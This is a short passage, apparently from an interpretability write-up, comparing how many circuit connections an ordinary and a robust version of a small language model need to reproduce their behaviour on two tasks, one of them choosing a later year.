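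Fewer features thus did not always mean fewer connections, and a larger circuit was not needed to reproduce the robust model's behaviour closely. This evidence comes from one small language model and one task on which the ordinary and robust versions were equally accurate. On a second task, choosing a later year, the robust model again needed fewer connections to reach 95%, but it also performed worse.
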